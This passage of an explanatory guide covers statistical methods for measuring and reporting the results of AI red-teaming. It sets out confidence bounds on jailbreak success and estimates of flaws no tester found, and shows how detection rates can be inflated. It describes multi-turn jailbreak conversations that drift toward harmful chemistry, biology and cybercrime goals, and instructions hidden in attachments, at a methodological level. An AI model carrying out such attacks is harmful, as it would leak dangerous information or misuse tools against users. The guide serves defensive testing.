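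Each harmful goal has a set of 100 related but less harmful questions, with links between those that are similar in meaning but not near-duplicates. The program builds a conversation by choosing a sequence of these questions at random under one of four rules. The first rule picks each question independently and sometimes adds a jailbreak. The second and third follow the links, and one of them requires the conversation to end on a question close to the goal. The fourth tends to move closer to the goal after an answer and further away after a refusal.

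The program draws 50 conversations for each goal and rule. GPT-4o then judges whether any of the model's replies gave away the harmful information. Wang and colleagues use the number of conversations with such a reply to calculate a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, the exact two-sided counterpart of the bound above. Conversations under the adaptive rule can still be independent, because the program starts each one afresh and adapts only within it.

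The study covered six models and 68 goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime. On cybercrime with added jailbreaks, the median interval for DeepSeek-R1 was 72% to 94%. For Claude Sonnet 4, it was 3% to 21% under the rule used for DeepSeek-R1. Requiring the conversation to end near the goal raised Claude Sonnet 4's interval to 20% to 47% on the same goals.

The certificate covers the average conversation under the chosen rule. A real attacker can look for the conversations that work, so a low bound does not limit what they can achieve. The interval also does not account for GPT-4o's mistakes, which drawing more conversations would not remove. Changing the model makes the certificate out of date.

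Fifty conversations are too few to establish that a risk is very low. Even if none succeeds, the interval extends to 7.1%, which was the best median result any model achieved. Each interval also has a 5% chance of missing the true rate, so of the 272 intervals for each model (68 goals under four rules), up to about 14 could be wrong on average.

The shop could adapt the method by defining a distribution of email conversations that covers its own entry points and goals, and by checking outgoing mail and refunds instead of relying on a model's verdict. *Lumos* (2025) provides a programming language for writing such specifications, including the confidence level and number of samples. If 299 randomly drawn conversations produced no leak or improper refund, the shop could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of conversations from that distribution would produce either. It should publish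 the distribution with the claim, because a distribution of easy conversations would support the same claim.

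## Estimating the vulnerabilities that no test found

Neither the shop's field escape rate nor its seeded one can include a critical flaw that nobody has found, because the first counts only flaws that have surfaced and the second only those that the team put into the test copy. (The shop's figures are still invented.)

The number of unfound flaws may be large. *SoK* (2026), a survey of LLMs in vulnerability research, cites an estimate that others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) each year. The evidence is mixed on whether searching eventually uses up a program's flaws. One study found no clear depletion in mature software, while another found that flaws in the operating system OpenBSD declined after years of audits.

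The overlap between independent testers' findings gives some information about how many flaws remain unfound. Two teams that keep finding the same flaws have probably found most of those their methods can reach, but many more probably remain if the teams rarely find the same one.

### Two teams

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second catch. Software engineers have used this method, called capture-recapture, with reviewers who inspect the same program separately.

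Suppose two teams test the live assistant before release without sharing notes. Team A finds n₁ = 60 flaws and team B finds n₂ = 50. Someone outside both teams compares the reports and finds that m = 25 flaws appear in both.

1. Together, the teams found 60 + 50 − 25 = 85 distinct flaws.
2. Team B found 25 of team A's 60 flaws, or about 42%.
3. If team A's flaws are typical, team B found about 42% of all flaws. Its 50 finds are then 42% of the total, so the total is 120.
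4. That leaves 120 − 85 = 35 flaws that neither team found.

In symbols, m / n₁ = n₂ / N, so

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

The formula fails if the teams found none of the same flaws, because m is then zero. A version often used for small samples, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, avoids this and gives 119 here. The 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 100 to 160, so the teams may have missed about 15 to 75 flaws.

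### Several testers

With three or more testers, the usual tool is an estimator named after the statistician Anne Chao. Let t be the number of testers, D the number of distinct flaws they found, Q₁ the number that exactly one tester found and Q₂ the number that exactly two found. The estimated total is

N ≥ D + ((t − 1) / t) × Q₁² / (2Q₂).

To see why this is a lower bound, suppose each tester independently finds flaw i with probability pᵢ. The expected numbers of flaws found by no tester, one tester and two testers are

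Q₀ = Σ (1 − pᵢ)^t,

Q₁ = t × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(t−1),

Q₂ = (t(t − 1) / 2) × Σ pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)^(t−2).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives (Q₁ / t)² ≤ Q₀ × 2Q₂ / (t(t − 1)). Solving for Q₀ produces the last term of Chao's formula. The two sides are equal if every flaw is equally easy to find. If some flaws are harder to find than others, more remain than the formula estimates.

Böhme (*STADS*, 2018) brought this kind of estimate from ecology to fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of machine-generated inputs. He argues that a good lower bound is often more practical than an estimate of the total, which is imprecise when the sample has missed many species.

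### Flaws that turn up only once

A related calculation needs only one tester's finds. If a tester has made n finds, and f₁ flaws have turned up exactly once, the chance that the next find is a new flaw is about f₁ / n. This is because any of the n finds could have come last, and the last find would have been new only if its flaw appeared nowhere else in the list, which is true of f₁ of the n finds.

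This is the Good–Turing estimator. *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014) traces it to a 1953 paper by I. J. Good, who credited Alan Turing with the idea. According to Böhme, Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War.

Böhme demonstrated it by running the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, an image-processing library. He counted paths through the program's code because crashes are too rare to measure progress by. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had turned up exactly once, so the estimated rate of new paths was about one per 142,000 inputs. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had turned up exactly once, and the estimated rate had fallen to about one per 1.3 million. AFL had found no crashes, so any crash would involve a new path. The chance of a new path is therefore an upper limit on the chance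 that the next input causes a crash.

Chao's estimate of the total number of paths was less steady. It was about 6,370 based on Böhme's counts at 12 hours, but 5,408 after a week, when AFL had found 5,392. The earlier "lower bound" was therefore about 18% too high. That may be chance, but the formula also assumes that the odds of finding each path stay constant, and AFL can change those odds by building new inputs from those that reached new paths. Across six programs, with ten runs of 100 hours each, Böhme still found reasonably low bias that shrank as the number of inputs grew.

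In Böhme's example, the fuzzer AFL had reached 70.5% of the program's statements after ten minutes. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Forecasts for an adaptive attack on an LLM can also be too low, because discovering a new strategy can suddenly expose many flaws.

These estimates also cover only flaws that the tester can find. Suppose the 75 confirmed successes in the shop's first run came from four flaws, which turned up 50, 22, 2 and 1 times. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success exposes a new flaw is 1 in 75. The single-tester version of Chao's formula gives a total of 4.5 flaws, but the test copy contained 100. The testers had sent the same 50 test cases repeatedly, so the estimates apply only to flaws that those cases can expose. The shop can use its known-flaw set to check an estimator this way before relying on it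 for the live assistant.

### Three models and 121 issues

There seems to be no published application of capture-recapture to LLM red teaming, though a small one could easily go unnoticed. The six metrics of Wei and colleagues, for example, include the rate of discovery and the novelty of the findings, but not the number of flaws that remain undiscovered.

The best recent data on overlap come from a study of ordinary software by Echo, a software supply chain company with a commercial interest in the subject. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* describes the design. Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 each examined the same three open-source packages once, using Echo's own framework. They produced 446 initial findings. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, explains that Echo removed repeated reports,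 documented behaviour, false positives and issues that an attacker could not reach. That left 121 distinct potential issues:

| Found by | Issues |
|---|---|
| One model | 100 |
| Two models | 20 |
| All three models | 1 |

With three testers, Chao's formula gives

121 + (2/3) × 100² / (2 × 20) = 121 + 167 = 288.

By this estimate, the three models together found at most 42% of the issues. They made 143 finds (100 + 2 × 20 + 3 × 1), or about 48 each. Of these, 100 were unique to one model, so the Good–Turing estimate is that about 70% of a fourth model's finds would be new. That figure is probably somewhat high because three models are a very small sample.

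The counts closely fit a simple set of assumptions, but the fit does little to support them. If there were 288 equally hard issues and each model had a one-in-six chance of finding each one, the expected counts would be 100 single finds, 20 double finds and 1.3 triple finds. The first two are bound to match because Chao's formula uses them, and the third is a weak check because it depends on a single issue. The same data would also fit a program with thousands of additional flaws that these models almost never find.

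However, the models were not equally good, which can push Chao's estimate above the true total. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Claude Mythos had 25 findings that passed Echo's validation, GLM-5.3 had 9 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 8. If the models found issues in those proportions, and every issue was equally hard to find, the same overlap would correspond to about 246 issues instead of 288. The models also had different strengths. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for six of the seven passes on one package, while GLM-5.3 found six validated issues on another that both other models missed. Such specialisation reduces overlap even if few flaws remain.

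The estimate also depends on the formula. Böhme describes a simpler estimator, the first-order jackknife, which assumes there are roughly as many unfound flaws as single finds. Its version for three testers gives a total of 121 + (2/3) × 100, or about 188.

### What makes the overlap misleading

In the invented example, team A reported 60 flaws, team B reported 50, and 25 matched, so the estimate was 120. Each row below keeps those reports the same but changes the facts behind them.

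| What really happened | Better figure for the total | The estimate of 120 is |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of each team's unmatched finds were false positives | 50 × 40 / 25 = 80 | Too high |
| 5 more flaws were in both reports, but nobody recognised them as the same | 60 × 50 / 30 = 100 | Too high |
| Team B left out 5 flaws because it knew that team A had them | 60 × 55 / 30 = 110 | Too high |
| 5 of the 25 matches were really pairs of different flaws | 60 × 50 / 20 = 150 | Too low |
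| 20 of the 25 matches came from a scanner that both teams ran | 20 + 40 × 30 / 5 = 260 | Too low |
| 100 flaws were easy and 100 were hard; team A found 54 and 6, team B 46 and 4 | 200 | Too low |

Two testers rarely make the same mistake, so most false positives appear in only one report and inflate the estimate. In Echo's study, 55 findings rated High or Critical went through automated testing, and 13 failed. If 24 of the 100 single finds were false, about the same proportion, Chao's estimate would fall from 288 to 193. A finding that fails an automated test may still be real, and Echo cautions that passing one does not mean the software's maintainers have confirmed it.

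Some false finds do appear in several reports, as when all 25 of Snyk's model runs reported the same nonexistent SQL injection. Such shared errors can push the estimate the other way, because they look like genuine overlap.

Matching the reports is difficult because testers may group the same problems differently. In Japan AISI's *AI Experiment Notes*, three models reviewed the same ordinary software and reported 15, 13 and 13 issues. The first model's count was higher partly because it listed similar problems separately for each place or route where they occurred. If another tester reports those problems as one flaw, some of the first model's entries will have no match and will look like flaws that only one tester found.

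Broad categories cause the opposite error. SRLabs' *beyond fable*, a security consultancy's comparison of four models, counts 53 categories of vulnerability, of which all four models caught only two. Two models can catch the same category by finding different flaws, so there may have been even less overlap between individual flaws. (One of the four models also examined only one of the two programs.)

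LLM flaws are particularly hard to match because testers have to infer each weakness from the emails that worked. The shop can match them using the one-repair rule it uses to group related flaws, then recalculate the estimate with the doubtful matches reversed. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) recommends that reports on LLM-assisted searches separate raw candidates, deduplicated candidates and accepted findings. An overlap estimate needs each tester's accepted, deduplicated findings.

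Shared methods are probably the biggest problem for the shop. If both teams start from the same public attack collection, they will find the same flaws and may conclude that few remain. Giving both teams the same attack software, or running it twice, has much the same effect.

Testers who coordinate can cause the opposite problem. If they avoid repeating one another's work, treating them as independent would overestimate the number of remaining flaws. PentesterLab (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave 45 AI agents a shared forum and had them search 15 open-source projects. The agents could specialise and decide where to look, and their finds overlapped surprisingly little with those of agents assigned separate areas.

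Differences in difficulty lower the estimate, since both teams tend to find the easy flaws. Chao's formula allows for this only by giving a lower bound. No calculation can estimate how many flaws there are that none of the testers could have found. Böhme compares these to animals small enough to slip through a net. For example, if neither team can edit a help page, a flaw exploitable only through help pages will never affect the overlap between their findings.

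### Critical flaws alone

The testers found 18 critical flaws in the live assistant before release. Suppose team A found 12 of them and team B found 10, with 4 found by both. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30, so the testers missed an estimated 12, an escape rate of 40%. Only 4 critical flaws that were in scope and present during testing surfaced in the first year, so up to 8 more may still be in the assistant.

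The 95% confidence interval for the total runs from 19 to 90, which implies an escape rate of 5% to 80%. The interval is wide because the estimate depends on only four shared flaws. One more shared flaw would have lowered the estimate to 24, and one fewer would have raised it to 40.

Even much better teams would not rule out an escape rate above the shop's 10% limit. If each had found 16 critical flaws and they had shared 14, the total found would still be 18, and the estimate would be 18.3. The interval would run from 18 to 22, so the teams could still have missed 4 of 22, or 18%. The true figure could be even higher, because the interval does not account for shared methods or flaws that are hard to find.

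Disagreement about severity also makes the estimate less certain. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) describes 27 published flaws for which Claude Mythos Preview's severity ratings could be compared with later reviews. The model had rated eight critical, and only one kept that rating. In Echo's study, GLM-5.3 rated one flaw critical, Claude Mythos rated it high, GPT-5.6 Sol classified it as documented behaviour, and automated validation rated it low. With four shared critical flaws, downgrading one raises the estimated total from 30 to 33, and downgrading two raises it to 40.

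The shop should therefore keep this estimate out of its release rule. It can still use the overlap to decide whether to hire a third team. If 14 of the 18 critical flaws each appeared in only one team's report, another team with different methods would probably find more.

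## Interpreting and reporting a rise in detection accuracy

Suppose the shop hires that third team and replaces much of its manual testing with an automated attack search. A year later, it reports that detection accuracy has risen from 70% to 90%. (These figures are also invented.) Detection accuracy here means the detection rate, the share of known flaws that testing finds. The testing may well be better, but the shop also updated its set of flaws that year, and a detection rate can rise for several reasons unrelated to the quality of the attacks.

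### What can raise the figure

| What changed | How it shows | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Better testing | The new version finds flaws that the old one missed in the same set | Run both versions on one frozen set |
| An easier test set | The old version also scores higher on the new set | Run the old version on the new set |
| A leaked test set | The gain is large on old flaws and small on fresh ones | Run both versions on flaws that nobody involved has seen |
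| A different class mix | The total rises while the rate within each class barely moves | Recalculate both years with the same class weights |
| A new evaluator | Old responses get new labels | Score the stored responses with both evaluators |
| A lower decision threshold | False alarms rise along with finds | Apply both thresholds to the same scores, and have a person confirm each find |
| More attempts | The additional finds come late in the run, from flaws that rarely trigger | Count only the finds within the old number of attempts |
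| A changed target system | Old attacks succeed more often than they used to | Replay the old tests on a stored copy of the old system |

More attempts per flaw can by themselves produce a large rise in detection accuracy. Suppose the old testing always finds 60 of 100 flaws, never finds 10, and triggers each of the other 30 on 2% of attempts. With 20 attempts per flaw, it finds about 10 of those 30, for a total of 70. With 60 attempts, it finds about 21, for a total of 81. The extra finds are real, but they come from tripling the number of attempts rather than from better attacks.

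A lower threshold can add false finds. Suppose the shop stops asking a person to confirm each success and counts a flaw as found once the evaluator marks any attempt on it as successful. The evaluator wrongly marks 5% of failed attempts as successes. If these errors are random, 20 failed attempts on a flaw have a 64% chance of producing at least one false success. About 19 of the 30 missed flaws would then count as found, and the detection rate would rise from 70% to about 89%.

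Changing the evaluator can matter as much as changing the attacks. In the study by Erez and colleagues, evaluator accuracy on garak's attacks rose from 72% to 89% with no change in the responses. Correcting the reference answers can have a similar effect. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on a study that tested 14 leading models on benchmarks including a customer-service one with known grading errors. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, almost all the scores for how well these same models predicted their own failures improved.

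### The crossed comparison

The shop runs both versions of its testing on both sets of flaws to separate the effect of the testing from the effect of the test set. It prepares two copies of the assistant with the same model version, instructions, tools and settings, so that they differ only in their known flaws. The same evaluator scores every response at the same threshold, and both versions of the testing get the same number of attempts.

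| | Old set of 100 flaws | New set of 100 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Old testing | 70% | 78% |
| New testing | 86% | 90% |

The shop reported a rise in detection accuracy from 70% to 90%, or 20 percentage points. But the old testing scores 8 points higher on the new set than on the old one, so the new set is easier. The new testing adds 16 points on the old set and 12 on the new one. Better testing therefore accounts for 12 to 16 of the 20 points, and the easier set for the other 4 to 8. The exact split depends on whether you change the testing or the set first in the calculation.

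The smaller gain on the new set could indicate leakage, since the people who built the new testing had read last year's report on what the old testing missed. But the old testing also missed fewer flaws on the new set, 22 instead of 30, which left less room for improvement. As a share of the flaws the old testing missed, the gain is almost the same on both sets, at 55% and 53%. Leakage would have been a much more likely explanation if the gain had nearly disappeared on the new set.

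*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives a similar rule about what to hold constant. The network, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the European Union, advises using the same scoring criteria and graders in every comparison. It allows prompts to differ between models if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. The shop is comparing attacks, so the attacks should differ while the scoring stays the same. The network also asks evaluators who revise a test to record what they changed, why, and how the results differed.

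The shop cannot always repeat the old testing. The people who took part now know some of the flaws, so the shop has to give their old instructions to a different group or compare only the automated parts. If the supplier has withdrawn the model that last year's assistant used, the shop has to run both the old and the new testing against the current model. It should then use the new result from the old testing as the baseline, because last year's 70% was measured on a different target.

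### The same flaws, before and after

On the old set of 100 flaws, the results of the two versions overlap as follows:

| | New version finds the flaw | New version misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version finds the flaw** | 67 | 3 | 70 |
| **Old version misses it** | 19 | 11 | 30 |
| **Total** | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The 67 flaws that both versions find and the 11 that both miss do not help to show which version is better. The exact McNemar test therefore uses only the 22 flaws on which the versions differ. If the versions were equally good, each of these flaws would be as likely to favour one version as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance that at most 3 of 22 tosses favour the old version is

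(1 + 22 + 231 + 1,540) / 2²² = 1,794 / 4,194,304 ≈ 0.0004.

The four numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways to choose 0, 1, 2 or 3 flaws out of 22. Doubling the result, to allow for an equally lopsided outcome in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.0009, so chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the rise is 7 to 25 percentage points.

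Comparing the two rates' separate intervals would have been less informative than the paired test. The shop's intervals, 60.4% to 78.1% and 77.9% to 91.5%, overlap slightly, even though the paired test leaves little doubt about the difference. Both versions faced the same flaws, so differences in difficulty between flaws largely cancel out in the paired test. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) warns that a model scoring 87 on 100 questions may be no better than one scoring 83, whose 95% interval is 74% to 89%, because the two models' intervals overlap. That caution is sensible if only the totals are available.

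The test assumes that the 22 results are independent. Suppose that 15 of the 19 gains came from one new technique for hiding instructions in attachments. The shop would still have found 15 more flaws, but it would have much less evidence that the new version is better at finding flaws in general. The most cautious treatment counts those 15 gains as one, which leaves 5 results in favour of the new version and 3 in favour of the old, with a p-value of 0.73. The shop should look up which attack produced each gain.

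### The critical flaws

The shop then checks the severity ratings it set before testing. All 3 flaws that only the old version found are critical, compared with 1 of the 19 that only the new version found.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| All flaws found | 70 of 100 | 86 of 100 |
| Critical flaws found | 17 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Other flaws found | 53 of 80 | 71 of 80 |
| Seeded escape rate | 15% | 25% |

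The new version missed 3 critical flaws that the old version had found, and it found 1 that the old version had missed. It therefore found 15 of the 20 critical flaws, down from 17, and the escape rate rose from 15% to 25%. The overall detection rate went up because the gains among the other 80 flaws far outnumbered the losses among the critical ones.

This second change could easily be due to chance. The versions differ on only 4 critical flaws, split 3 to 1, which gives a p-value of 0.63 on the exact McNemar test. Even a 4 to 0 split would give 0.125. For the p-value to fall below 0.05, the versions would have to differ on at least 6 flaws, and if they differed on exactly 6, all would have to favor the same version. A test with 20 critical flaws can therefore miss a serious loss, so the shop can't take the high p-value as evidence that the new version finds critical flaws just as well.

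Randomness in the testing could also explain the three lost flaws. If each version has an 85% chance of finding any given critical flaw in a run, the new version would miss, on average, 2 or 3 of the 17 that the old version happened to find. The shop can run both versions several more times to see whether the new one reliably misses the same three.

Those extra runs would show only whether the new version is worse at finding three particular flaws. The shop would need to test more critical flaws to learn whether it is worse at finding them in general. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* similarly separates benchmark accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for the wider population are larger because they allow for the choice of questions, so two models can differ significantly on the fixed set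 but not on the wider population.

NIST also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical arguments, but they answered individual table questions more consistently than individual logic questions. Similarly, a testing programme may miss the same 14 flaws in every run or different ones each time.

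In the meantime, the shop can use both versions. Together they found 89 of the 100 flaws and 18 of the 20 critical ones, so 10% of the critical flaws escaped. Running both costs more, and running either version twice might produce part of the same gain. But the shop can at least keep the old attacks that found the three lost flaws and repeat them in every future test.

### Percentage points and relative change

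The same result can look different depending on how the shop expresses it. An increase in detection accuracy from 70% to 86% is 16 percentage points, or 23% relative to the starting figure (16 / 70 ≈ 0.23). The share of flaws that testing missed fell from 30% to 14%, a relative decrease of 53%, so the shop could truthfully say that it cut the share of missed flaws by more than half.

The escape rate for critical flaws rose by 10 percentage points, or 67% in relative terms, while the number found fell by 12%. A writer who chose the most flattering figure for the whole set and the mildest for the critical flaws would report a 53% drop in missed flaws and a 12% drop in critical flaws found. Giving the counts of flaws found, which went from 70 to 86 of 100 overall and from 17 to 15 of 20 for critical flaws, lets readers calculate any of these percentages themselves.

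### When a bonus depends on the number

If the testers' bonus depends on the detection rate, the simplest way to raise the rate is to add easy flaws. Adding 50 flaws that the old version always finds raises its rate from 70 in 100 to 120 in 150, or 80%. Removing 10 flaws that it never finds, perhaps on the grounds that they are unrealistic, raises the original rate to 70 in 90, or 78%. Neither change helps the testers find anything new. A team can also raise the rate by splitting one flaw that it found into five.

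The escape rate is even easier to change because it depends on fewer flaws. The new version missed 5 of 20 critical flaws. If someone lowers the severity of 3 of those 5, the rate becomes 2 of 17, or 12%. The shop could then report that its escape rate fell from 15% to 12%, even though the number of missed critical flaws rose from 3 to 5 under the original severity ratings.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated scoring can lead evaluators to test what a machine can score easily rather than what they wanted to measure. The shop can detect a leaked address with a text search, but judging whether a refund was improper may take a person. Over several years, a team short of time could fill its test set with address leaks without intending to.

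The shop can make distortion harder by giving control of the flaw set and the severity ratings to someone whose pay does not depend on the results. Each report should first give the rate for flaws carried over from the previous set, then the rate for new ones, and explain every removal and change in severity. ISED recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the system's developer. For an internal team, that disclosure should include any bonus tied to the figure.

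### The minimum report

A reader needs ten pieces of information to interpret a rise in detection accuracy. The right-hand column shows what the shop would publish about its two runs on the old set.

| Item | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity and formula | Detection rate: known flaws found / known flaws in the set. Seeded escape rate: critical flaws missed / critical flaws in the set |
| Unit | One flaw, meaning a weakness that a single repair would remove |
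| Test-set source and date | 60 planted flaws and 40 reproduced from past findings; frozen on 12 January, before either run |
| Class mix | Email text 40, attachments 25, help pages 20, order notes 15 |
| Evaluator and its error rates | Sensitivity 79% and specificity 95%, from an audit of 340 responses; a person confirmed every find |
| Attempts | 20 per test case and one full run for each version |
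| Severity rule | The shop's written rule; two people rated every flaw before testing |
| Observation window | None for the seeded rate; the field escape rate was 6 in 24 after twelve months |
| 95% intervals | Detection: 60–78% before, 78–91% after. Escape: 5–36% before, 11–47% after |
| Results by class | Email text 34 to 38 of 40, attachments 18 to 22 of 25, help pages 10 to 16 of 20, order notes 8 to 10 of 15; critical flaws 17 to 15 of 20 |

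The shop should also name the versions of the assistant, its model and the evaluator, and list anything it did not test. Results improved at all four entry points, so a reader who saw only that breakdown would have no reason to suspect a problem with critical flaws.

### How official guidance compares

No single official document asks for exactly this list. NIST's guidance has more on statistics and OWASP's has more on security.

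NIST published a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the three stages the draft covers: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims that go beyond what the benchmark tested.

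The draft also suggests reporting results for individual test items as well as totals, according to Princeton University. For the shop, this would mean publishing whether each version found each flaw. From the totals of 70 and 86 alone, a reader can't tell whether the new version found everything the old one did plus 16 more flaws, or missed 14 that the old one found and gained 30. The McNemar p-value would be about 0.00003 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. The reader also couldn't see that the flaws the new version stopped finding were critical.

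The Princeton researchers want the guidance to also recommend that evaluators report worst-case results and the spread of severity, because averages can conceal rare but catastrophic failures. Their own work supports this. When they read full records of AI agents handling customer-service tasks, they found that the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which the accuracy scores had not revealed. They also recommend running every task several times, and ran each one five times in their study.

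These documents only partly cover attack testing. NIST's draft deals with automated benchmarks, and the international network explicitly excludes red-team testing from its guidance. A team can use their rules on scoring and uncertainty but has to find a severity rule elsewhere.

OWASP fills some of that gap. It asks testers to report how often each finding recurs instead of a single pass or fail, and to set minimum coverage in advance, including the number of test inputs. For AI agents, it bases severity on how much the agent can do unsupervised, whether the effect lasts between sessions, whether it can spread to other agents and whether anyone can undo it. It also warns against dismissing a high-impact outcome just because it seldom occurs in testing. However, its nine steps for testing prompt injection do not include reporting confidence intervals or the evaluator's error rates.

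ISED comes closest to the shop's list in what it asks to be reported about the evaluator. It calls for the prompt and version of any model used as a judge, and the extent to which people checked that model's decisions. Because a full security report can teach attackers what works, ISED also recommends giving different readers different amounts of detail. The shop could publish each flaw's class, severity and result, and send the working emails only to the people who will fix the flaws.

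A newer NIST draft, AI 200-2, explains how to design an evaluation for a particular organisation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method for building custom tests, which suits an application like the shop's better than a general benchmark. The comment period closed on 6 October 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST has also started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen. This addresses leakage, but the programme will start with models that process images as well as text.

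### Reading a published claim

Buyers of security testing often have to judge a claim from much less information. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* reports that many can't tell whether a vendor tests how a system behaves or only runs a packaged set of jailbreak prompts. EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, a public collection of records on how developers and researchers evaluate AI models, treats each missing field as a claim that nobody made, and buyers can do the same with incomplete reports. For example, if a vendor reports 95% detection without giving the number of attempts, the buyer should not assume that the system would do as well in a single run.

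The list can also be applied to a stronger claim, from the 2026 attack study by Kurakin and colleagues. The success rate against all four target models rose when Gemini 4 Argon replaced Gemini 3.6 Flash as the attacker. Both attackers had the same scenarios, targets and limit of 150 queries, and the condition for success, a particular tool call, is easy to check directly. This rules out most of the alternative causes, so the stronger attacker very probably explains the rise.

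The study measures attack success rate, though. Nobody knows how many of the 100 scenarios are vulnerable, so the study can't show what share of the vulnerable ones either attacker found. The improvement also depends heavily on the target. It was 48 percentage points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 42 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only 14 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, where the weaker attacker already succeeded 83% of the time. For Gemini 4 Argon, which largely resisted both attackers, the rate rose from 0% to 13%, so the relative change is undefined.

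That zero makes a paired test possible from the published totals. If the weaker attacker never succeeded, every scenario on which the two attackers differ favours the stronger one. If 13% means 13 of the 100 scenarios, the exact McNemar p-value is 2 / 2¹³, or about 0.0002. For the other targets, a reader would need the result of each scenario to run the test.

A company cannot derive an escape rate for critical vulnerabilities from these results, because the goals were mostly harmless and there were no defences outside the models. To learn whether the stronger attacker would find more of its critical flaws, the company has to run both attackers on its own set of known flaws.
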